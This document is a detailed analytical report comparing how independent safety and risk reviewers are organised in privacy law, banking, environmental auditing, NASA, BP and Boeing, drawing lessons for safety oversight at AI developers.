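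The system also scans product proposals and catches problems while engineers are still writing code. This could reduce Meta's dependence on questionnaires and find faults like the one in Messenger Kids, which no form would have revealed. Protti reported better outcomes but gave no error rates. Meta could estimate them by planting known problems and counting how many the AI system and the human reviewers each find. An AI developer that used one of its models to review another would also face the risk that both might miss the same danger because their training was similar.

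### The European data protection officer

Articles 37 to 39 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, an adviser whom they may not punish for her advice. These organisations include public bodies and companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data about them. Many of the German privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed held an earlier version of this post.

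The officer must know data protection law, and her employer must involve her early in any matter concerning personal data. She advises the company, monitors whether it follows the law and acts as a contact for the regulator. She reports directly to the highest level of management, which may not tell her how to do this work or dismiss her for doing it.

The data protection officer has no authority to stop a product. If she advises against one and the managers launch it anyway, they have still complied with the GDPR's rules on her position, even if the product turns out to be illegal. Her contact with the regulator gives her some indirect influence, because the regulator can order the company to stop using the data.

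A data protection officer may have another job in the company as long as the two do not conflict. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the test for a conflict in the X-FAB Dresden case, *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2023). X-FAB had removed its data protection officer from that post because he also chaired its works council and the company thought the two posts conflicted. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 9 February 2023, C-453/21, X-FAB*, there is a conflict if the officer's other job involves deciding why and how the company uses personal data. The law firm Matheson gives chief operating officer and chief technology officer as common examples of such jobs.

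National courts must apply the test case by case. Germany's Federal Labour Court later decided that X-FAB had been entitled to remove its data protection officer. The Court of Justice also allowed countries to protect these officers from dismissal more strongly than the GDPR does, JD Supra reported. Regulators have since enforced the rule on conflicts of interest. Norway's regulator followed similar reasoning when it imposed a 4 million kroner fine, according to Mondaq.

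The EU's code of practice for AI developers already separates the head of research from the executive who monitors safety. A rule like the GDPR's would also make it awkward to give that executive a veto, because she would later have to check decisions she had helped to make. The GDPR avoids this by leaving decisions to managers, who can ignore the data protection officer's advice.

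## Statistical studies and experiments on independent reviewers

A data protection officer can only advise, but a bank's risk manager can often refuse a loan. Banks also know which loans went unpaid, so economists can measure whether an independent reviewer improved the results, which none of the privacy studies could do.

### A second decision-maker for risky mortgages

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications that a major European bank received between 2008 and 2011. The bank rewarded its loan officers for lending more, while its risk managers earned a fixed salary and took the blame when too many loans went bad.

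The 2014 working paper, which has the detailed figures, describes the process. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's software produced a risk rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst). The loan officer could approve a safe-looking application alone, but a riskier one went to a risk manager, who made the final decision. The bank rejected the worst applications, fewer than 1% of the total, without further review.

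The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the documents and discussed them with the loan officer by phone or email. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, which nobody had budgeted for and their income could not cover. The loan officer had a reason to overlook this, but the risk manager turned the application down.

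The risk managers saw only the riskier applications. Of the loans they approved, 3.18% defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of the loans that loan officers approved alone. The riskier loans would probably have defaulted more often whoever approved them, so the higher rate doesn't show that the risk managers' review was ineffective.

Berg avoided this problem by looking at applications close to the cut-off for a review. From May 2009, applicants seeking to borrow between 90% and 100% of a home's value needed a risk manager's approval if their rating was 6, 7 or 8, but not if it was 5. An applicant rated 6 is slightly riskier than one rated 5, so without a review the 6s should default a little more often. But only 2.54% of them defaulted, compared with 4.36% of the 5s. After allowing for the general trend across ratings, Berg estimated that the review cut the odds of default by 66%,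 or about 2.8 percentage points.

Before May 2009, the bank did not require a review at a rating of 6, and default rates did not fall between 5 and 6. This suggests that the review caused the later drop, rather than something else about a rating of 6. Berg also compared the kinds of application that came under review in May 2009 with those that the new rule did not affect. The odds of default fell by almost 60% more in the first group. An improving economy could have helped both groups, but it probably wouldn't have caused a sudden drop in one of them in the month when the rule changed.

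Loan officers could also have cheated by adjusting an applicant's details until the software no longer required a review. The bank had recorded the figures that loan officers first entered, so Berg could work out which applications should have gone to a risk manager. Using those figures reduced the estimated effect only slightly, from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9.

### Different incentives or a second look

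Berg thinks the reviews worked because risk managers had different incentives, and compares them to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who "doesn't know more" but has the job of arguing against a candidate for sainthood. The reviews improved the loans of experienced and inexperienced loan officers about equally. If the reviews had worked mainly because risk managers were more experienced, they should have helped the inexperienced officers more.

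This is only indirect evidence about expertise, because Berg measured experience by how many applications a loan officer had handled in the past year. A risk manager might still know things that a busy loan officer does not. The bank also never sent applications to a second loan officer for comparison, so some of the benefit may have come from having any second person read the file.

An experiment with bank loan officers more directly supports the idea that incentives affect judgement. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risktaking*, loan officers, many with years of experience, rated the same loans as significantly less risky when their pay encouraged approval than when it depended on how the loans performed. An embedded safety engineer whose bonus depends on a launch might underestimate a model's risks in the same way, without meaning to deceive anyone.

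Berg's risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed, which makes the fall in defaults more surprising. If 5 of every 100 applicants would have defaulted, halving the default rate among the 80 approved would leave two defaulters in that group. The other three must have been among the 20 rejected. The risk managers, who had never met the applicants, would have caught 60% of the future defaulters while rejecting a fifth of the applications.

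They may really have been that good, but some loan officers may also have prepared their applications more carefully, or discouraged weak applicants, because they knew that someone would check. Berg suggests that a devil's advocate works this way, since the Church rarely rejects a candidate. A central safety unit that seldom blocks a release might also have a large effect, so a low number of vetoes does not prove capture.

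The bank's risk managers had real authority, but it was limited by an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications. Each loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager. This let risk managers learn which officers to trust, though it might also have made them reluctant to disappoint familiar colleagues. Defaults fell despite the commitment and any such reluctance.

The result comes from one bank during and after a financial crisis, and it applies most clearly to applications near the cut-off. Ratings also came in whole grades, so applicants rated 5 and 6 were similar but still differed somewhat. Berg's two methods agree, which makes it less likely that those differences explain the result.

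### Banks with powerful risk officers

A chief risk officer tries to influence how much risk a whole bank takes. That is closer to the work of a senior safety officer at an AI developer than reviewing one mortgage at a time is.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at each of the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies. The index used measures of the chief risk officer's power, such as seniority and pay. Companies that scored highly in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer of the riskier mortgage-backed securities and were less active in some kinds of derivatives trading. They also had a lower risk of large losses in 2007 and 2008.

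The published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers 1995 to 2010. Companies with a higher score tended to have lower tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses) in the following period. They also earned a higher return on assets, so their caution did not seem to cost them money overall. Of these outcomes, tail risk is the most relevant to AI safety, where the main worry is also a rare disaster.

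However, a cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments. The bank would then be safer even if the risk officer achieved nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by adjusting for differences in size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives. They also compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any constant caution. Finally, they allowed for a bank's past risks affecting its later controls, as when it hires a stronger risk officer after heavy losses.

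These methods can't fully account for a change in management's attitude to risk. A new chief executive who wants a safer bank might promote the risk officer and start selling risky assets in the same year. A statistical comparison could then attribute the effects of both decisions to the risk officer.

Attitudes across the industry were also changing. According to *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, banks' annual reports used the word "risk" 170 times on average in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. A bank that appointed a risk officer in those years might have become more careful anyway. The same paper also raises the possibility of what Sagan would call overcompensation, where some banks take more risk because they feel confident in the new oversight.

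### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether it matters whom the chief risk officer reports to. They had this information for 85 mostly large US banks. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement.

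The average bank in this group lost about 26% of its share value between July 2007 and December 2008. Aebi and colleagues compared banks whose risk officers reported to the board or to the chief executive with banks that had neither arrangement. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, they estimated that returns were 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officers reported to the board and 28 points lower at banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive. Profits followed the same pattern.

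These differences are very large, but they come from 13 banks. If one bank in the group of seven had done 70 points worse through bad luck, the group's average would have fallen by 10 points.

Careful banks may also have chosen to have their risk officer report to the board. Aebi and colleagues recorded the reporting lines in 2006, so a bank's poor results in the crisis could not have caused its reporting line. Banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis tended to do badly again, so the researchers also adjusted for results in 1998, and the pattern remained. A better solution would have used a factor that affected a bank's reporting line but had no other connection to its results, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no valid way to do this.

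Other signs of good risk management did not predict better returns. Putting the chief risk officer on the executive board made no clear difference. In the researchers' first set of estimates, having a risk committee that met four times a year was associated with returns about 12 points lower than having no committee, and only committees that met more than six times a year were associated with any benefit. Fewer than a quarter of the 85 banks had a risk committee, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But we would expect this pattern if some of the committees were symbolic compliance.

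In a larger sample of 372 banks, those with more directors who had been executives at banks or insurers had worse returns during the crisis. Aebi and colleagues cited other research in which boards with more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis. Similarly, an AI developer that filled its safety committee with experienced AI researchers might narrow the expertise gap but end up with a committee that favored ambitious releases.

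Share returns are also an imperfect measure of safety, because they reflect losses to the bank's owners. An AI accident could harm other people far more than it harms the developer's shareholders.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) could decide whom the reviewers worked for, unlike the researchers who studied banks.

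Gujarat requires many of its most polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

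The trial included 473 factories, mostly in textiles, and lasted two years. The researchers randomly put about half of the factories under new arrangements:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
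- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old arrangements, auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but when the colleges took their own measurements, 59% exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new arrangements reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

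Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. They reported more violations at the factories the researchers had assigned them to than at the factories that had hired them. A firm captured by a factory that hired it could still report fairly truthfully where it was assigned, so the difference was not simply that honest firms had joined the trial.

About six months after the last audits, factories with more honest auditors polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other factories. This estimate depends partly on a few factories with extremely high readings, and it falls to about 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The researchers had reason to think the extreme readings were real, since those factories had often broken the rules before.

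Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what factories did when the regulator was likely to act on them, and it penalized large violations far more often than small ones. The regulator threatened factories with closure or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where they exceeded a limit by more than ten times, compared with under 10% of cases where they exceeded it by less than half.

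The trial gives the strongest evidence that reviewers' dependence on the people they review can corrupt their findings. It can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because each factory got all four. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers had not randomised the bonus separately. They also warned that over a longer period the people who checked the auditors might begin to collude with them.

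These auditors were outside contractors, while an embedded safety engineer is an employee, but similar conflicts can arise inside a firm. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency where two teams judged the same kind of complex debt. The internal surveillance team judged it more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business. The difference between the teams' judgements also predicted which ratings the agency would later lower.

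The trial applies more directly to outside evaluators of AI developers. A developer that chooses its own evaluator, pays it and decides whether to rehire it is in much the same position as a factory in Gujarat. Moving evaluators outside the company would not remove this conflict of interest. A shared fund that assigned evaluators to developers could help, although evaluators who need months to understand a company's systems could not change clients every year. Duflo and colleagues made a similar point about financial auditors and suggested longer assignments for complicated work.

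### Influence through tools

Many risk managers can't stop a project or call in a regulator, so they have to compete for managers' attention. Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two UK banks for five years to find out how they did this (*How do risk managers become influential?*, 2014).

In *How experts gain influence*, the same researchers call the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's risk managers took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialism. Organisation charts alone would not have shown this difference, which is a problem for studies like Ellul and Yerramilli's that rely on formal signs of power.

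The researchers found that Saxon's risk managers were better at several things, including working with other teams and explaining technical matters to them. The researchers also paid particular attention to "toolmaking", meaning how risk managers adopt, use and change tools. With a useful tool, people can draw on an expert's judgement in meetings she doesn't attend. For example, if a risk manager builds a forecast that business managers use in their planning, they will see her estimate of the possible losses before they decide what to do.

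A central safety unit could do something similar by building tests that engineers run on every new version of a model. Engineers would learn about problems early, and the unit would not have to wait for someone to ask its opinion. This might give the unit some of the advantages of embedding without making its staff depend on the engineers' managers for promotion.

But a tool can lose the expertise that went into it, like the privacy assessment that became a chart on engineers' desks at two of the companies Waldman described. A safety specialist who wants engineers to adopt her test also has a reason to make it quick and easy to pass. The study covered only two banks and examined influence, not losses.

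### Surveys of privacy teams

Surveys can cover far more companies than a field study. If researchers found in a survey that companies with a dedicated privacy team give privacy a higher priority and invest more in it, this would be weak evidence that creating a team changes how a company behaves.

The team's salaries count as privacy spending, so a company that hires ten privacy specialists at $200,000 each will report spending $2 million more on privacy even if its products stay the same. Executives may also have created the team because they already considered privacy a priority. If the head of privacy fills in the survey, she may overstate how much her company cares about privacy.

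Differences in company size could also distort the results, as differences in programme age could in the comparison of firms with and without security champions. Large companies are more likely to be able to afford a separate team, and they also spend more on almost everything else. Comparing companies of the same size would reduce this problem but not the other difficulties.

### Why AI developers cannot simply repeat these studies

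Berg could measure the effect of a review because mortgage defaults are fairly common and banks record them. If about 4.4% of loans normally default and a review halves that rate, a researcher needs roughly 1,000 loans with a review and 1,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Severe failures of AI models are probably much rarer. If one major release in 1,000 led to a catastrophe and an independent safety unit halved this risk, detecting the improvement with the same confidence would take about 47,000 releases with the unit and 47,000 without it. If the industry made 100 major releases a year, the study would take about 940 years, and around 70 catastrophes would occur during it.

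Researchers could count lesser failures instead, such as cases where users get a model to give dangerous instructions. An AI developer could copy the bank's rule by requiring central approval only for releases above a certain risk score, then compare the number of incidents on either side of that score. But the reviewers who are best at preventing common failures may not be the best at preventing rare ones, just as a bank with excellent mortgage reviewers could still collapse because of its derivatives.

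People who review AI models also have less information than the bank's risk managers, who had income statements, property appraisals and a rating based on hard data. Even if the risk managers' different incentives mattered more than their knowledge, they already knew enough to judge a mortgage. The right incentives may not help much if an independent reviewer cannot tell whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon. Berg's result is therefore a better guide to AI work where reviewers can easily understand the evidence, such as checking whether engineers ran the required tests and reported all the results.

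The Gujarat trial may transfer more easily, because the researchers did not have to wait for a disaster. They measured the same pollutants again to check whether auditors had reported the truth. An AI developer could have a separate team rerun a random fifth of its safety tests without telling the original testers which ones. Each release involves many tests, so the developer could soon learn whether embedded staff were reporting lower risks than the second team found. However, rerunning a flawed test would not reveal the flaw.

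Reported scores that cluster just below a limit can be a warning sign even before anyone repeats the tests. In Gujarat, 73% of the auditors' particle readings at factories under the old arrangements were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. An AI regulator could look for test scores that cluster just below the level at which a developer's safety framework requires more precautions. Such a cluster would not prove cheating, since engineers might have improved a model until it narrowly passed. Duflo and colleagues could rule out the equivalent explanation, that factories had reduced their emissions until they narrowly complied, only because the colleges had measured them again.

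## Accident investigations in spaceflight, oil and aviation

Severe failures are usually too rare for useful statistics, but investigators can trace a single one back through an organisation's emails, budgets and reporting lines. They did so after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010 and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In each case they attributed the failure partly to who had control over the experts responsible for safety. NASA, BP and Boeing all changed their reporting lines afterwards.

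### NASA before Columbia

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Sixteen days later the damaged shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

NASA had been warned many times that its safety staff lacked independence. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission told the agency to set up a safety office independent of its programmes, with direct authority over safety. NASA opened an office at headquarters, but its head could only set policy and advise, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. In 1990 the government's auditors recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. A review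 in 1999 and a task force in 2002 found the same lack of independence.

By 2003 the shuttle programme was "buying" as much safety work from the safety offices at NASA's centres as its budget allowed. The safety experts therefore depended for their livelihoods on the programme they were supposed to oversee. One manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston held safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters at the same time, and before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters that covered his own work. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, the safety staff belonged to the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch. The board that investigated the Columbia accident worried that inspectors there would become too "familiar" with the work they checked, though it thought safety practices on the shop floor were effective. It mainly criticised the people who were supposed to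 look at the shuttle as a whole.

During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit to see how badly the foam had damaged its wing. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures. They relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. The people running the model had recently taken over the job from a more experienced team in California, and nobody asked that team for help. The engineers' first briefing took 40 minutes, but the managers in charge of the mission heard only a three-minute version. Other engineers emailed their concerns, but the emails never reached those managers. Safety staff attended meetings at every level but were largely silent.

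Capture only partly explains the safety staff's silence. They also had no means of doing a detailed analysis themselves. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described them as able either to rubber-stamp the programme's engineering or to argue in a meeting where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". A new reporting line would not have helped them much in such an argument. An AI developer's safety staff would be in a similar position if they had to ask the model team for the computing power to run their tests.

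### The technical authority

The board found a better model in the US Navy, whose nuclear-powered ships had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In the Navy's reactor programme, an engineering organisation with its own budget controls the technical requirements and decides when to waive them, and managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot. The shuttle programme, by contrast, controlled its own waivers. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The programme had 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

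The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical standards, approve any waivers to them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to take direct control of the programme's safety staff. The technical authority was the more unusual idea because it would make some decisions itself, using engineers who understood the hardware, whereas a typical central risk function reviews other people's decisions.

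The comparison with the Navy is suggestive, but the reactor programme differed from NASA in many other ways that might explain its record. The programme's director serves for at least eight years, its training is relentless, and its leaders seek out minority opinions. The board's other example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% with these checks, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, but it did not adjust for differences between the rockets.

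NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, called the technical authority one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations. In 2004 he chose Walter Cantrell, a retired admiral, to help set it up, SpaceNews reported. NASA gave the authority to "warrant holders", senior engineers who were each responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, or for an engineering discipline. One of its principles was that a technical authority "acts as an individual, not an organization", according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). This made it harder to blame a committee for a bad waiver. By spring 2005 the warrant holders were evaluating the risks of the first flight since the accident. Some people complained about how long this took, but Wayne Hale, who chaired the shuttle's mission management team, thought it would "help keep program management on track".

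NASA later replaced the warrant holders with a broader system. Its *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three kinds of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, the authority passes from the administrator through three chiefs at headquarters to the centre directors, who delegate it to selected people. Some of those people work inside the projects.

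NASA funds its technical authorities separately from the projects, and a safety lead paid by her project can support the process but does not hold technical authority. This rule addresses the board's complaint about "buying" safety. An engineer can work on a spacecraft every day and still have a separate chain of appeal. If she and the project manager disagree, each can take the dispute to their own superiors and, if necessary, to the administrator. Under NASA's project rules, the manager may meanwhile proceed at his own risk, as long as the next level of management knows.

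NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a training presentation, cites past cases of production pressure as a reason for the agency's technical authority system. NASA reviewed the system in 2018 and kept its structure, according to its *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* from that year.

### What happened when NASA's safety chiefs objected

The separate chain of appeal was tested in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew and returned safely. Scolese and O'Connor had not taken their objection further because the crew could have waited on the space station for a rescue if the foam had damaged the shuttle.

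Unlike the engineers' emails in 2003, this objection reached Griffin, who made the decision and had to explain why he disagreed. Scolese became NASA's associate administrator the following year, so objecting does not seem to have damaged his career. The arrangement protected the people who objected and made sure that Griffin heard them, but neither Scolese nor O'Connor could stop the launch.

The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that changing reporting lines made it safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate there would still have been about a 68% chance of 22 safe flights in a row. NASA had also started to inspect the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, which could have made the flights safer on its own.

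### BP's engineers before Deepwater Horizon

BP ran its refineries and oil regions almost as separate companies. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, the company centralised control of financial performance but not of process safety (preventing fires, explosions and major leaks). In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had given refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining their responsibilities for process safety.

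Five years later, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins studied both accidents. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, a paper he wrote with Monteiro and Frutuoso e Melo, summarises his argument. BP's engineers answered to local line managers, who were also trying to cut costs and keep up production. When an engineer proposed a safer way to do something, the manager could reject it before any senior engineer had considered it. Experts at head office wrote safety guidelines but did not check whether the local units followed them.

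BP had central safety staff. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the company had appointed a safety chief after Texas City, and by 2010 Mark Bly was its head of safety and operations, according to Dittrick's *BP sets up safety division, restructures upstream*. But Bly had less power over local decisions than local managers did. According to a question that reporters put to BP in ProPublica's *The Questions BP Didn't Answer* (2010), the company moved a safety oversight team in Alaska to a lower tier of management and cut its direct line to the head of the business.

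Many companies try to avoid this problem by giving a local safety manager two bosses, one in the business unit and one at head office. Monteiro and colleagues argue that one boss usually ends up with the real power, and that it tends to be whoever picks the safety manager, sets her goals and judges her performance, partly because people want their boss's approval as well as the money. If that boss runs the business unit, head office becomes an advisory group that hears about a problem only when the unit asks for help. They prefer to have the safety manager answer to head office and provide a service to the business unit. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in its account of its 2026 reorganisation. To judge whether it works that way in practice, an outsider would need to know who decides on the safety specialists' promotions.

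The researchers support their argument with three cases from an oil and gas company where one of them did fieldwork in 2016 and 2017. They chose the company because its safety function was highly decentralised. The cases show how local control can weaken a safety decision, but they cannot show that central control would have produced a better one, because the researchers had no centralised company for comparison.

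### BP's safety and operational risk function

BP announced a new safety and risk function in September 2010 and put Bly in charge of it. According to BP's *Dudley Sets Up New Safety and Risk Unit* (2010), Bly would report to the chief executive, Bob Dudley. The function would embed its own experts in exploration projects, refineries and other operations, audit those operations against common standards, and have the authority to intervene in all of BP's technical activities. The business units remained accountable for their operations (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). But the embedded experts belonged to the new function, so an engineer could work at a refinery without depending on its manager for her career.

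Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018) reports Hopkins's view that BP had reversed its decentralised structure and that safety experts could now make themselves heard in the boardroom. BP's leak figures also improved, from 103 process safety events in the two most serious categories in 2015 to 72 in 2018. The total rose to 98 in 2019, which BP attributed mainly to recently acquired sites. It had fallen to 38 by 2024, according to BP's *Safety*, and BP reported 27 for 2025.

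Some of the large fall from 103 to 27 has nothing to do with safety. The figure for 2024 leaves out four recently acquired businesses, and BP had sold some big operations, including its Alaskan oilfields. The rest of the industry also tightened its practices after the blowout. The figures don't cover how often the function's staff intervened or whether managers accepted what they said. Most of the events are far smaller than Deepwater Horizon, and BP could easily go decades without another disaster on that scale whether or not the function worked.

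The function reported directly to the chief executive for about five years. BP then put safety and operational risk under a new deputy chief executive, Lamar McKay, who had been running the oil and gas production business and would also oversee strategy and technology (BP, 2016). McKay was senior enough to defend the function, but he had more reasons than a dedicated safety chief to care about production. The function's specialists were still working with BP's businesses in 2019. BP reorganised the whole company in 2020 and again in July 2026, when its new chief executive, Meg O'Neill, wanted clearer accountability and faster decisions (Energy Connects, *BP CEO Shakes Up Structure in Push Back to Oil and Gas*, 2026). Both aims are reasonable, but safety staff with the power to intervene will sometimes slow a decision on purpose.

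### Boeing's engineers who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that new aircraft designs are safe, but it has too few engineers to check everything. It therefore lets manufacturers' employees approve much of each design on its behalf, which is called delegated certification. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing had broader authorisation to choose the engineers itself, and they answered to Boeing managers. They had real stop authority because they could refuse to approve part of a design, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion.

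Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

A US House committee investigated the MAX's certification and published its final report in September 2020. It had obtained an internal survey from 2016, when Boeing was still seeking certification. Among the delegated engineers who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

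The House committee also found that delegated engineers knew about problems and did not tell the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Some delegated engineers knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing shared the result with the FAA. Boeing later discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots about conflicting sensor readings did not work on most MAX aircraft. A delegated engineer accepted the company's plan to postpone the repair until 2020.

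Besides pressure, scattered information was a problem. An international group of regulators found in 2019 that Boeing had spread its information about MCAS across so many separate documents that the FAA struggled to see how the system would affect the whole aircraft. Even an engineer willing to object might not have seen a reason to if they had only one of those documents.

In 2019 Boeing began to change its reporting lines so that engineers throughout the company would report to its chief engineer instead of the heads of its businesses, and a new product safety organisation would oversee the delegated engineers. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each delegated engineer individually and prohibited managers from interfering with their work. When FAA staff interviewed 32 of these engineers in 2021, about a third still described difficulties such as pressure from the company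 or trouble being open with the FAA.

Congress had also ordered a review by an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's new way of managing the delegated engineers had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through an engineer's salary or layoff ranking. It also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, and that some employees doubted they could report a problem without retaliation. These findings are fairly direct evidence that the reform was unfinished, because Boeing had changed who supervised the engineers' official work without fully separating their careers from the rest of the business.

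Better protection for these engineers would not have prevented every kind of failure. In January 2024 a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. Design engineers would not normally have seen that mistake. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in 2022 and again in 2025, so the company's engineers were still acting for the regulator in 2026.

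### Where the appeals end

All three organisations kept their safety experts near the work rather than moving them to a distant office to review it once finished. NASA's technical authorities can sit in projects, BP put safety staff in its refineries, and Boeing's delegated engineers still work for Boeing. The reforms changed who pays these experts, who judges them or who hears their objections.

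Boeing's case suggests that the authority to stop work does little good unless the people who hold it are protected from pressure by their employer. Boeing's delegated engineers had more formal power before the crashes than NASA's safety staff had before Columbia, because Boeing needed their approval. They were also close enough to the work to know about some of the problems. Yet many felt pressure from the company, and some of what they knew never reached the FAA. An AI developer would take a similar risk if it gave an embedded safety engineer a veto over releases but let the head of the model team decide whether she was promoted.

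Someone also has to make the final decision on an appeal. At NASA that is the administrator, who is responsible both for safety and for launching missions. At BP it was the chief executive, who has to make a profit. Boeing's engineers can go outside the company to the FAA, which doesn't sell aircraft, but the House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical specialists at Boeing's request. Companies can also capture outside regulators, and an engineer who expects this has less reason to risk approaching one.

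### How far to trust the investigators

Investigators study failures, which makes it easy to blame whatever the failures have in common. If four out of five organisations with dangerous technology let operating managers control their safety staff, and this made no difference to safety, there would still be about a 51% chance that three accidents picked at random would all involve such organisations. To learn whether the arrangement is dangerous, researchers would also have to count the organisations that use it and have had no accident.

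Hindsight adds to the problem. NASA's safety staff depended on the programmes for funding throughout the 87 successful shuttle flights between Challenger and Columbia. Before the Columbia accident, an observer could have cited those flights as proof that the arrangement worked. Investigators who know that a warning was correct also tend to underestimate how many false alarms managers were hearing at the time. A board that has to recommend something may prefer a structural explanation because an organisation can change its reporting lines within months.

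Central safety functions have not prevented disasters either. NASA had a safety office at headquarters when it lost Columbia, and BP had a head of safety when the Deepwater Horizon exploded. The Japanese power company TEPCO held central risk management meetings before the 2011 accident at its Fukushima nuclear plant. Monteiro and colleagues quote the official investigation, which found that a severe nuclear accident had never appeared on TEPCO's list of risks. TEPCO said the plant's own department was responsible for nuclear safety, which resembles the shirking that Sagan warned about. The company responded by creating an independent nuclear safety function reporting directly to its board.

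Investigators found people who had known about the danger, and could often identify the manager or meeting where the information stopped, which a count of accidents could not show. Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia to answer a specific question, for example, and identifiable managers refused. This detail makes the structural explanation more believable, especially alongside the experimental evidence from Gujarat's auditors.

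Hopkins goes further than most investigators in claiming that structure largely determines an organisation's culture (quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog, *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, 2019). If he is right, a company that wants people to speak up should start by changing whom they report to. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that structure mattered but described culture as a force that can persist through reorganisations. Boeing's experience fits the Columbia board's view better, because employees still worried about retaliation more than four years after the company began to change its reporting lines. Hopkins could reply that Boeing's managers still had some control over salaries and layoffs.

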